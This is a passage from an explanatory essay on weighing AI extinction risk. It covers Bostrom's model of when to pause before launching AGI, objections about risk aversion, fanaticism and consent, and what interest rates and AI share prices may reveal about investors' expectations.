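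If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in this example would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk today were 80%, the best plan in the same example would be to use the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

The case for hurrying depends on assumed rates of safety progress. If the burst of progress did not come during the pause, people who had rushed to build AGI would have given up years of earlier safety research and gained little from pausing. The model also assumes that faster development does not make the system more dangerous.

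In another version, nobody knows the risk, but researchers run tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. With AGI five years away, as before, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other cases, the tests shorten the pause because good results justify launching sooner. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

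### How pauses can go wrong

All these calculations assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work might move to less careful countries, or into secret military projects if the rules exempt national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, partly because the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill and may always prefer to wait a little longer.

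Bostrom is least worried about a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer and do more damage, and a worldwide ban would have the highest risk of becoming permanent. But he estimates that today's leads are only a few months long, and many of the pauses he recommends last more than a year, so a company acting alone could not manage them. He suggests that American and Chinese developers might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

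One critic replied that many of these dangers come from failed pauses, and that a properly enforced pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers, so his warning does not show that a pause would be worse than no pause. But it is a good reason to ask how a proposed pause would work before deciding how long it should last.

### A 97% risk and the death of 97% of people

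According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that, under this reading, AI could be worth building even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so this outcome counts as an improvement under the simple model, just as a 97% chance that everyone dies does. Most people would find the certain death of 97% monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble with everyone's life is worse, because in the other case the surviving 3% could rebuild.

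Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out inequality and diminishing utility. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery could be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to judge the two cases differently, and also not to judge either by average years of life alone.

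### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if ordinary medicine can slow ageing. Suppose it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years. The death rate would fall to 0.5% a year, and at a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just a third of a percentage point. If safety work lowered the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait until the risk fell to about 4%, compared with 19% when remaining life expectancy is 40 years.

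Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI is ready. In one example, where AGI is available now with an 80% risk, the best pause rises from 6 to 18 years, or to 34 years if the discount rate is also halved. Critics complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a drop is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify waiting longer, but replied that longevity research has been slow so far and very few people choose to be frozen. AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which he sees as another reason to pause late. He gave no probability for a breakthrough, so the death rate he assumes is too high for readers who expect one within their lifetimes.

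### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

People also want things other than more years of life for themselves. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, mentioned happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Haggstrom made a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!* He guessed that most people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticised Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

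Bostrom expects the effects of concern for family to roughly cancel, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better. He has no answer within the model to the wish for humanity to survive, and says it needs a separate analysis. This is the most serious gap, since people alive today can care about humanity's future without holding an impersonal view.

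Another reader estimated the effect of this concern by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, which removes two-thirds of the risk to everyone who might come after them.

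Bostrom accepts that the paper covers only part of the question. He does not regard the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered view, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He had planned a second analysis that would put humanity's survival first, but said he might never write it. The paper states that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the paper's statement that it leaves out future people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present reckless-sounding policies as the results of a calculation rather than as his recommendations. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a vague argument for speed despite these caveats.

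### An earlier model that puts humanity's survival first

A simpler timing model from 2021, which Bostrom cites, counts only whether humanity survives and reaches its full potential. It weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, which a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent. If the background risk is *λ* a year and safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to:

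*λ* / (*λ* + *r*)

If life after success has no limit, Bostrom's formula becomes the same as the 2021 model's, with the ordinary death rate in place of *λ*. The results differ greatly because individuals die at a rate of about 2.5% a year, while the 2021 model's example uses a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

| If the launch risk falls by 10% a year | Ordinary deaths (2.5% a year) | Extinction from other causes (0.1% a year) |
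|---|---|---|
| Launch when the risk reaches | 19% | 1% |
| Wait if the risk is 20% now | About 5 months | 29 years |

The 0.1% is an assumption too, and someone who expects other technologies to become much more dangerous should use a higher figure and launch sooner. In the 2021 model, individual governments may accept more risk than is best for humanity, because they fear their own destruction as well as humanity's. By its formula, a government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of about 9%.

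## Risk aversion, tiny probabilities and consent

In the models by Jones and Bostrom, the best choice is whichever has the highest expected utility, even when it has a large chance of killing everyone. Many philosophers doubt that people should choose this way. A 2022 interview has become a standard illustration of the problem.

### Doubling the world or destroying it

Sam Bankman-Fried was head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading donor to effective altruism when Cowen (2022) interviewed him in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. He thought that anyone who wants the greatest total happiness should be neutral about risk. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried seemed willing to play, provided that the two Earths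 could not interact, since people from one might otherwise have settled the other anyway. When Cowen suggested that repeated bets would leave nothing, he replied that they might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths, but all of it comes from a 0.51¹⁰ chance (about one in 840) of having 1,024 Earths. Otherwise nothing survives. After 35 rounds the expected value is about 2 Earths, and the chance of survival is about one in 17 billion. Another round always raises the expected value, so there is no best time to stop, but a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1.

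Someone who cares equally about everyone has no obvious reason to apply diminishing marginal utility to this game. The prize is a second planet full of people as happy as those on the first, rather than more wealth for the same people, and diminishing utility would count the second planet's lives for less. It would also favor refusing to play. If utility is the square root of the number of Earths, one round has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 = 0.72, which is less than the 1 from not playing.

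*Flipping out: the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends taking the bet, arguing that people's intuitions about such cases are terrible and that there is no paradox for anyone who fully accepts the premises. Bankman-Fried's willingness to take the bet later damaged his reputation. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reported that the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case described him as willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued. Bankman-Fried's crimes do not settle whether his answer about the bet was wrong.

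A company that builds one powerful AI system after another may be making a series of smaller bets of this kind. Ten systems that each had a 2% risk of causing extinction would have a combined risk of 18%, even if each looked worthwhile by itself.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person can rationally refuse such bets. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) explains the theory with a choice between two jobs. A dull but stable job has a utility of 4. A start-up job has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7.

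The expected utility of the start-up can be built up in steps, beginning with the worst outcome. The worker is certain of at least 1, has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of getting another 2, and a 1% chance of getting a final 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

This is slightly better than the stable job. Buchak's theory changes the weight on each step by applying a function *r* to its probability. A cautious person might square the probabilities, so that *r*(*p*) = *p*²:

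1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10

That person should take the stable job. Someone who likes risk might use the square root of each probability instead, which raises the start-up's value to 4.88. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the theory gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the status quo has a utility of 1, successful AI has a utility of 3, and catastrophe has a utility of 0. If the risk of catastrophe is *x*, going ahead has an expected utility of 3 × (1 − *x*), which exceeds the status quo's 1 if the risk is below 67%. Squaring the probability of success gives 3 × (1 − *x*)², and the cutoff falls to 42%. The table shows how the cutoff changes with the value of success. A value of 35 matches Bostrom's comparison of 1,400 years of life with 40.

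| Utility of success | Cutoff with expected utility | With squared probabilities | With cubed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 31% |
| 35 | 97% | 83% | 69% |

Buchak's kind of caution is separate from diminishing marginal utility, because the utilities already reflect how much the person values each outcome. In some of Jones's models, marginal utility diminishes so quickly that total utility has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth cannot justify a risk above a few per cent. Squaring probabilities sets no such limit on the acceptable risk, which would be as high as 99% if success had a utility of 10,000.

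Diminishing utility may also fail to explain why people are cautious with small sums. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone always refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich or poor they are. If diminishing utility were the only reason, they would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum at all, which seems absurd.

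Another argument for Buchak's theory comes from choices that the economist Maurice Allais studied in the 1950s. In a simple version, a person prefers a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of a large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one. No set of utilities can explain both preferences, since the small benefit would have to be worth more than half as much as the large one in the first choice and less than half as much in the second. Squaring the probabilities allows both preferences, for example if the small benefit is worth 1 and the large one is worth 5.

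Critics reply that people with such preferences can end up accepting a sure loss or turning down a sure gain, like the victim of a Dutch book. Buchak argues that none of these objections proves the preferences irrational. The theory also lets people choose their own function *r*, so two people who agree on every probability and utility can still have very different cutoffs.

Caution favours the status quo less strongly when the status quo is itself risky. Suppose that without AI there is an 80% chance of a utility of 1.25 and a 20% chance of 0. The expected utility is still 1, but squaring the 80% probability reduces the value of the status quo to 0.8. The cutoff for going ahead then rises from 42% to 48%.

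### Whether caution can count against survival

Longtermism is the view that ensuring a long and good future for humanity is the most urgent priority. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) combines longtermism's usual values with Buchak's theory and reaches the disturbing result that together they can favour hastening extinction. This is because a long future might be miserable, for example if a small elite enslaved everyone else, and a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst possibility.

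Pettigrew's model has four possible futures and measures utility in years of extremely happy life. The two longest futures each last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. The last column shows the weight of each future for someone who raises probabilities to the power 1.5. Such a person values a 50% chance of 100 units at about 35 units.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight after allowing for risk |
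|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

With ordinary probabilities, the happy future matters a hundred times as much as the miserable one, and a donation that cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would add about a billion happy years of life on average. With the adjusted weights, the miserable future matters almost five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the donation counts as harmful under these weights, and the cautious person should prefer to make extinction more likely.

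Pettigrew does not recommend this. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermist values, but takes no position himself. The result depends on how the values of the two extreme futures compare. At this level of caution, tripling the value of the happy future would reverse the result, but at a power of 1.6 even an eightfold increase would not.

The argument so far applies only to people who are cautious. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of a climber leading seven others, all roped together, up a dangerous mountain. They agree on the odds and on how much a view from the summit or a serious injury would matter, but three of the eight would rather turn back. The leader cannot consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that anyone whose choices might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes among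 those affected. Buchak goes further and would use the most cautious reasonable attitude unless the other person's attitude is known. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict, since it can be acceptable for a government to build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer several replies in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They doubt that anyone needs to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except perhaps elected representatives and legal proxies. They also describe a case where doing so leads to odd results. In this case, a government has to choose between two policies, and Ann and Bob both have the preferences that Allais described.

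| Chance | First policy: Ann | First policy: Bob | Second policy: Ann | Second policy: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Small benefit | Large benefit | Large benefit | Small benefit |
| 1% | Small benefit | Nothing | Nothing | Small benefit |
| 98% | Small benefit | Nothing | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. But in every row the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial government should be indifferent between them, and it would be hard to justify making a third person pay for the first policy.

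Respecting future people's attitudes to risk is also difficult, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. A couple might have a child now who would have risky prospects and grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child who would have safe prospects and grow up bold. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would favour the other choice. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* also argues that respecting each person's attitude to risk may fail as an approach when the population depends on the decision.

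Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that, whatever a person's attitude to risk, moving probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one is better than moving the same amount to extinction. People can make the first kind of shift by working against permanent dictatorship or war. Trying to bring about extinction could also make a miserable future more likely, since few people would volunteer to end humanity and the other ways of doing it are violent. This is a strong reply to Pettigrew's practical conclusion, but his argument still supports including futures worse than extinction in cautious reasoning about AI. A model that gives every catastrophe a utility of zero leaves them out.

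### Astronomical stakes

Longtermists have usually drawn the opposite conclusion from Pettigrew's, because they think the future could contain an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom made the classic case in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". He supposed that the group of galaxies around our own has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people, so 10²³ people could live there at once. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose trillions of possible lives.

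Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up only 1% of it, so a utilitarian should accept such a delay to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His 2026 paper recommends much shorter waits because it counts only people alive today.

Bostrom later gave a lower estimate that leaves out space travel. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

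Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such a small cut in existential risk is much larger than it sounds. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries, which requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. People who worry about existential risk often put this century's risk near 20%, about 100,000 times higher. Nobody today can control the risk in most of those later centuries.

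In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what follows if the risk stays constant. Let each century be worth *v* and carry a risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

A higher risk per century does not make it more valuable to cut this century's risk by a given fraction, because it also makes the future worth less. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, while at 0.1% it is worth 999. With a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth five centuries, counting the present one, so halving this century's risk to 10% is worth half a century (0.1 × 5). With a 2% risk, survival is worth 50 centuries, so halving this century's risk to 1% is also worth half a century (0.01 × 50).

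Thorstad shows how much this matters with an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. One version put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Allowing for a 20% risk of extinction from all causes each century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

The stakes are much larger if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity might be going through a "time of perils" and would become safe if it survived. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk later falls to a permanently low level.

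| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth would reduce the risk that much. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself would end the danger, which is the main reason many people working on AI expect such a large reduction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a well-behaved superintelligence or the settlement of space.

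A small credence in lasting safety is enough to change the result. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, in which case the cut is worth 0.1 centuries, and gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table. That 1% chance adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, 16 times as much as the other case adds. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reasons this way in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger concedes that Thorstad's points might make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable, but argues that this hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² happy people.

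As a commenter on that post pointed out, the case for reducing risk then needs more assumptions, including that technology can remove nearly all other dangers. It also depends more and more on futures that are very unlikely and extremely good.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem of tiny chances of huge rewards "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is only about a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true. But the promise has an expected value of about 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal becomes more sceptical, the mugger can make up for the lower probability by promising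 more happy days.

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a large enough prize always makes a gamble better than a modest certain gain, however small the chance of winning. Both fanaticism and its alternatives are hard to accept. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the years of life on offer by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything has fallen to about one in 22,000, and after 50,000 it is below one in 10²¹.

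Someone who accepts every trade is a fanatic, but refusing one means turning down a vast gain because of a tiny increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Hayden Wilkinson uses a similar series of steps in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022) to argue that fanaticism is the least bad option. One alternative is to put an upper limit on the total value of the world. Wilkinson objects, among other things, that extra happy lives would then add less value if the world had already contained a great deal of happiness. A choice that affects only future people could therefore depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though their happiness seems irrelevant.

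Buchak's theory does not remove the problem. Squaring turns a one-in-a-million chance into one in a trillion, but the mugger only has to promise a larger reward. Another proposal is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, but then the answer can depend on how people divide up a risk. If the threshold is one in a million, a person could ignore 100,000 separate dangers that each have a one-in-two-million chance of happening, although together they amount to a risk of about 5%.

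Infinite rewards cause worse problems. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any chance of infinitely many happy lives makes reducing existential risk infinitely valuable. A commenter replied that some chance of infinite value remains whatever anyone does, so every option would have the same infinite expected value and there would be no basis for choosing between them. Even Bankman-Fried told Cowen that his framework became hard to apply when infinities were involved.

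### One person's share of a large risk

Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a form of Pascal's mugging. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can reject the comparison, because 10% is not a tiny probability and the loss of everyone now alive is enough to justify concern without astronomical numbers. The comparison fits better when one person asks how much their own work would change the risk, since that change may be tiny.

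In 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help. The mathematician Timothy Gowers accepted a place on its advisory panel, although he was unsure how worried to be. In his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (0.001 × the roughly 8.3 billion people alive).

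The calculation assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead reduced a 10% risk by 0.1% of its size, the risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected number of lives saved would be 830,000. Both figures count only people alive today, so Thorstad's doubts about the distant future do not affect them.

If 1,000 mathematicians together achieved the larger cut, each would contribute, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, or 8,300 expected lives saved. People often act on chances this small, for example by fastening a seat belt for a long drive. This chance is also about ten billion times larger than the probability Pascal gave to the mugger's promise.

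The weak point in such calculations is the estimated effect of the work. Safety research might also speed up AI development or give companies false confidence. If there is a 60% chance that the mathematicians' work lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected cut is only 0.02 percentage points, or about 1.7 million lives. If each chance is 50%, the expected cut is zero. When the chance of success is one in a million, people seldom have good evidence that the chance of doing harm is smaller.

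### Risks that people have not agreed to

Nobody else on Earth had agreed to play Bankman-Fried's game. This objection is separate from the others because it would apply even if the odds were much better. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation if the patient consents, but may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would improve their life expectancy.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent also explains the climbers example better than Pettigrew's account does. On their account, the leader should turn back because of a duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor who doesn't know how cautious a patient is may still carry out a risky procedure the patient has agreed to. They claim only that such a duty fits common intuitions better than giving extra weight to cautious attitudes does, not that the duty exists.

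Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an action by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection must be answered separately, so a gain for one group cannot simply cancel a loss for another. Suppose half the population has 10 years left to live and the other half has 60, and AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of adding 20 years to each life. The older group's life expectancy rises from 10 years to 0.7 × 30 = 21, while the younger group's falls from 60 to 0.7 × 80 = 56. The average rises from 35 to 38.5, but the younger group still has a reason to object.

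Some contractualists would allow the gamble if it improved everyone's prospects. Johann Frick defends this approach with the example of mass vaccination, which may be in every child's interest beforehand even though the vaccine will kill a few of them. Others judge a policy by the objections of the people it eventually harms, who could say they lost their lives for the benefit of others. Extinction is unusual because nobody would survive to enjoy the benefits, so a failed gamble could not be justified to its victims by what other people gained.

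Rights-based views begin with each person's claim not to be killed or put in serious danger. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if every small risk of death violated someone's rights, nobody could drive a car. Sven Ove Hansson answers that people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair system that works to everyone's advantage. Drivers endanger other people but also benefit from being able to travel. AI would meet this condition only if its benefits reached the people it endangered, including those in poor countries who own no part of the AI companies. A 10% risk is also far greater than the risk from one car journey, and no company could compensate anyone after human extinction.

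One reply is that stopping AI also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as patients who will die of diseases that AI might have cured. A rule that required everyone's consent would let any one person block either developing AI or stopping it. Defenders of rights usually answer that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them, so a sick person's claim to help does not extend to help that puts everyone else at risk of death. This answer is less convincing if humanity also faces a high risk from wars or pandemics that AI could prevent, and many people who believe in rights allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake.

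People can also consent through their governments, although a majority vote does not mean that those who voted against the proposal consented to it. Elected representatives, unlike the heads of private companies, have some authority to accept risks for their citizens. But no government has that authority over people in other countries, who would also die if an AI caused extinction.

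## Market prices and bets

People who lend, borrow or bet can lose money when they are wrong, so their choices may be better evidence of what they believe than the probabilities of catastrophe they state. Economists have looked for evidence of beliefs about AI in interest rates and share prices, and a few people have bet directly on whether AI will end the world.

### Why interest rates might rise

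A real interest rate is the return a lender earns above inflation. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that real rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be rich in ten years, because an extra dollar will matter less by then, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead. If many people expect either outcome, fewer want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes the rate up.

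The usual formula is:

*r* = *ρ* + *σ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), *g* is growth in consumption, and *σ* is the curvature of utility. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

A higher risk of extinction raises *ρ*, the rate at which people discount the future. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, and otherwise expects the same income as now. If they borrow $10 at 100% interest, they will repay $20 only if humanity survives, so the expected repayment is $10. At any lower rate, they should want to borrow.

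Chow and colleagues put forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, into a model of this kind. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8%.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
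|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and not especially likely within 30 to 50. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who bet on higher rates could make a great deal of money, but Chow and colleagues leaned towards trusting the market. However, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress over the next few years, and investors may have done the same.

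Even if the argument is right, it provides very little information about p(doom). In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% increases the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors will value a bond at about the same low price whether they expect extinction or extreme wealth, because its payment would be worthless to them if they were dead and almost worthless if they were extremely rich.

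The evidence for the theory is also stronger for growth than for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth. The later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), finds a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. None of these economies grew at close to 30% a year. For extinction, Chow and colleagues had to rely on evidence of how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

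### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The official monthly real yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds was 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In July the real yield reached 2.91%, the highest since the government reintroduced 30-year inflation-protected bonds in February 2010, as Richter (2026) reported in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

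That is about 1.6 points above the level at the end of 2022. A rise of that size, if caused entirely by AI, would lie between the 20% and 45% rows of the table. But Richter blamed fears of inflation and the amount of new government debt. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* adds that AI companies' huge demand for finance could be raising borrowing costs, which could happen without anyone expecting 30% growth or extinction. Real rates had also risen by two points during 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, and Chow and colleagues attribute that mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

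The level of the rate is no easier to interpret than the change. Subtracting the model's 2.8% from November's 3.19% leaves about 0.4 percentage points, which would match a 0.4% yearly chance of extinction, or 11% over 30 years. The same subtraction for the end of 2022 gives a negative probability. Chow and colleagues knew their simple model overstated the normal level of rates and thought its predictions about changes were more useful.

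### How bonds respond to AI news

On this theory, news of faster AI progress should push interest rates up. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the reverse. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their expected date for AGI.

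In a simple model, each release would have lowered expected growth in consumption by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 points, which is more than the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find these changes surprisingly large, and they discuss other explanations:

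- AI may enrich people who own shares while making others fear for their wages and buy safe bonds.
- Wealthy people save a larger part of their income, so gains that go mostly to them increase the supply of savings.
- Faster growth could make American government debt safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of the income from AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise well beforehand. In a newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative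 AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new medicines that nobody can buy today, for example, people may want to save for them however rich they expect to be. In their June 2026 version, Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty about AI could lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would hold once temporary shocks have passed. Four estimates of it rose by about a percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021. But over the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle. Their release dates come largely from Andrews and Farboodi's list,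 so the two studies are not independent.

Officials at the US Federal Reserve also disagree. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest by increasing investment and reducing saving, while Chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. Until economists know whether AI pushes interest rates up or down, nobody can use those rates to work out the probability of an AI outcome.

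### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth may increase companies' profits, but it may also raise the interest rate investors use to discount those profits, and extinction would end the profits altogether.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that AI shares may be expensive partly because they insure households against losses from AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, leaving them with 25% less than before. The gains go to founders and early investors, whose private stakes households cannot buy.

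Publicly traded AI shares are the best substitute available. In a singularity, their dividends more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when households most need money, so households will pay extra for them, much as people pay for fire insurance.

If the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year, AI shares cost about 15.5 times their annual dividend and other shares about 11 times. The paper's formula gives almost equal ratios, 9.3 and 9.1, if households keep their full share of consumption. Nearly all of the gap is therefore what investors pay for insurance against losing part of that share.

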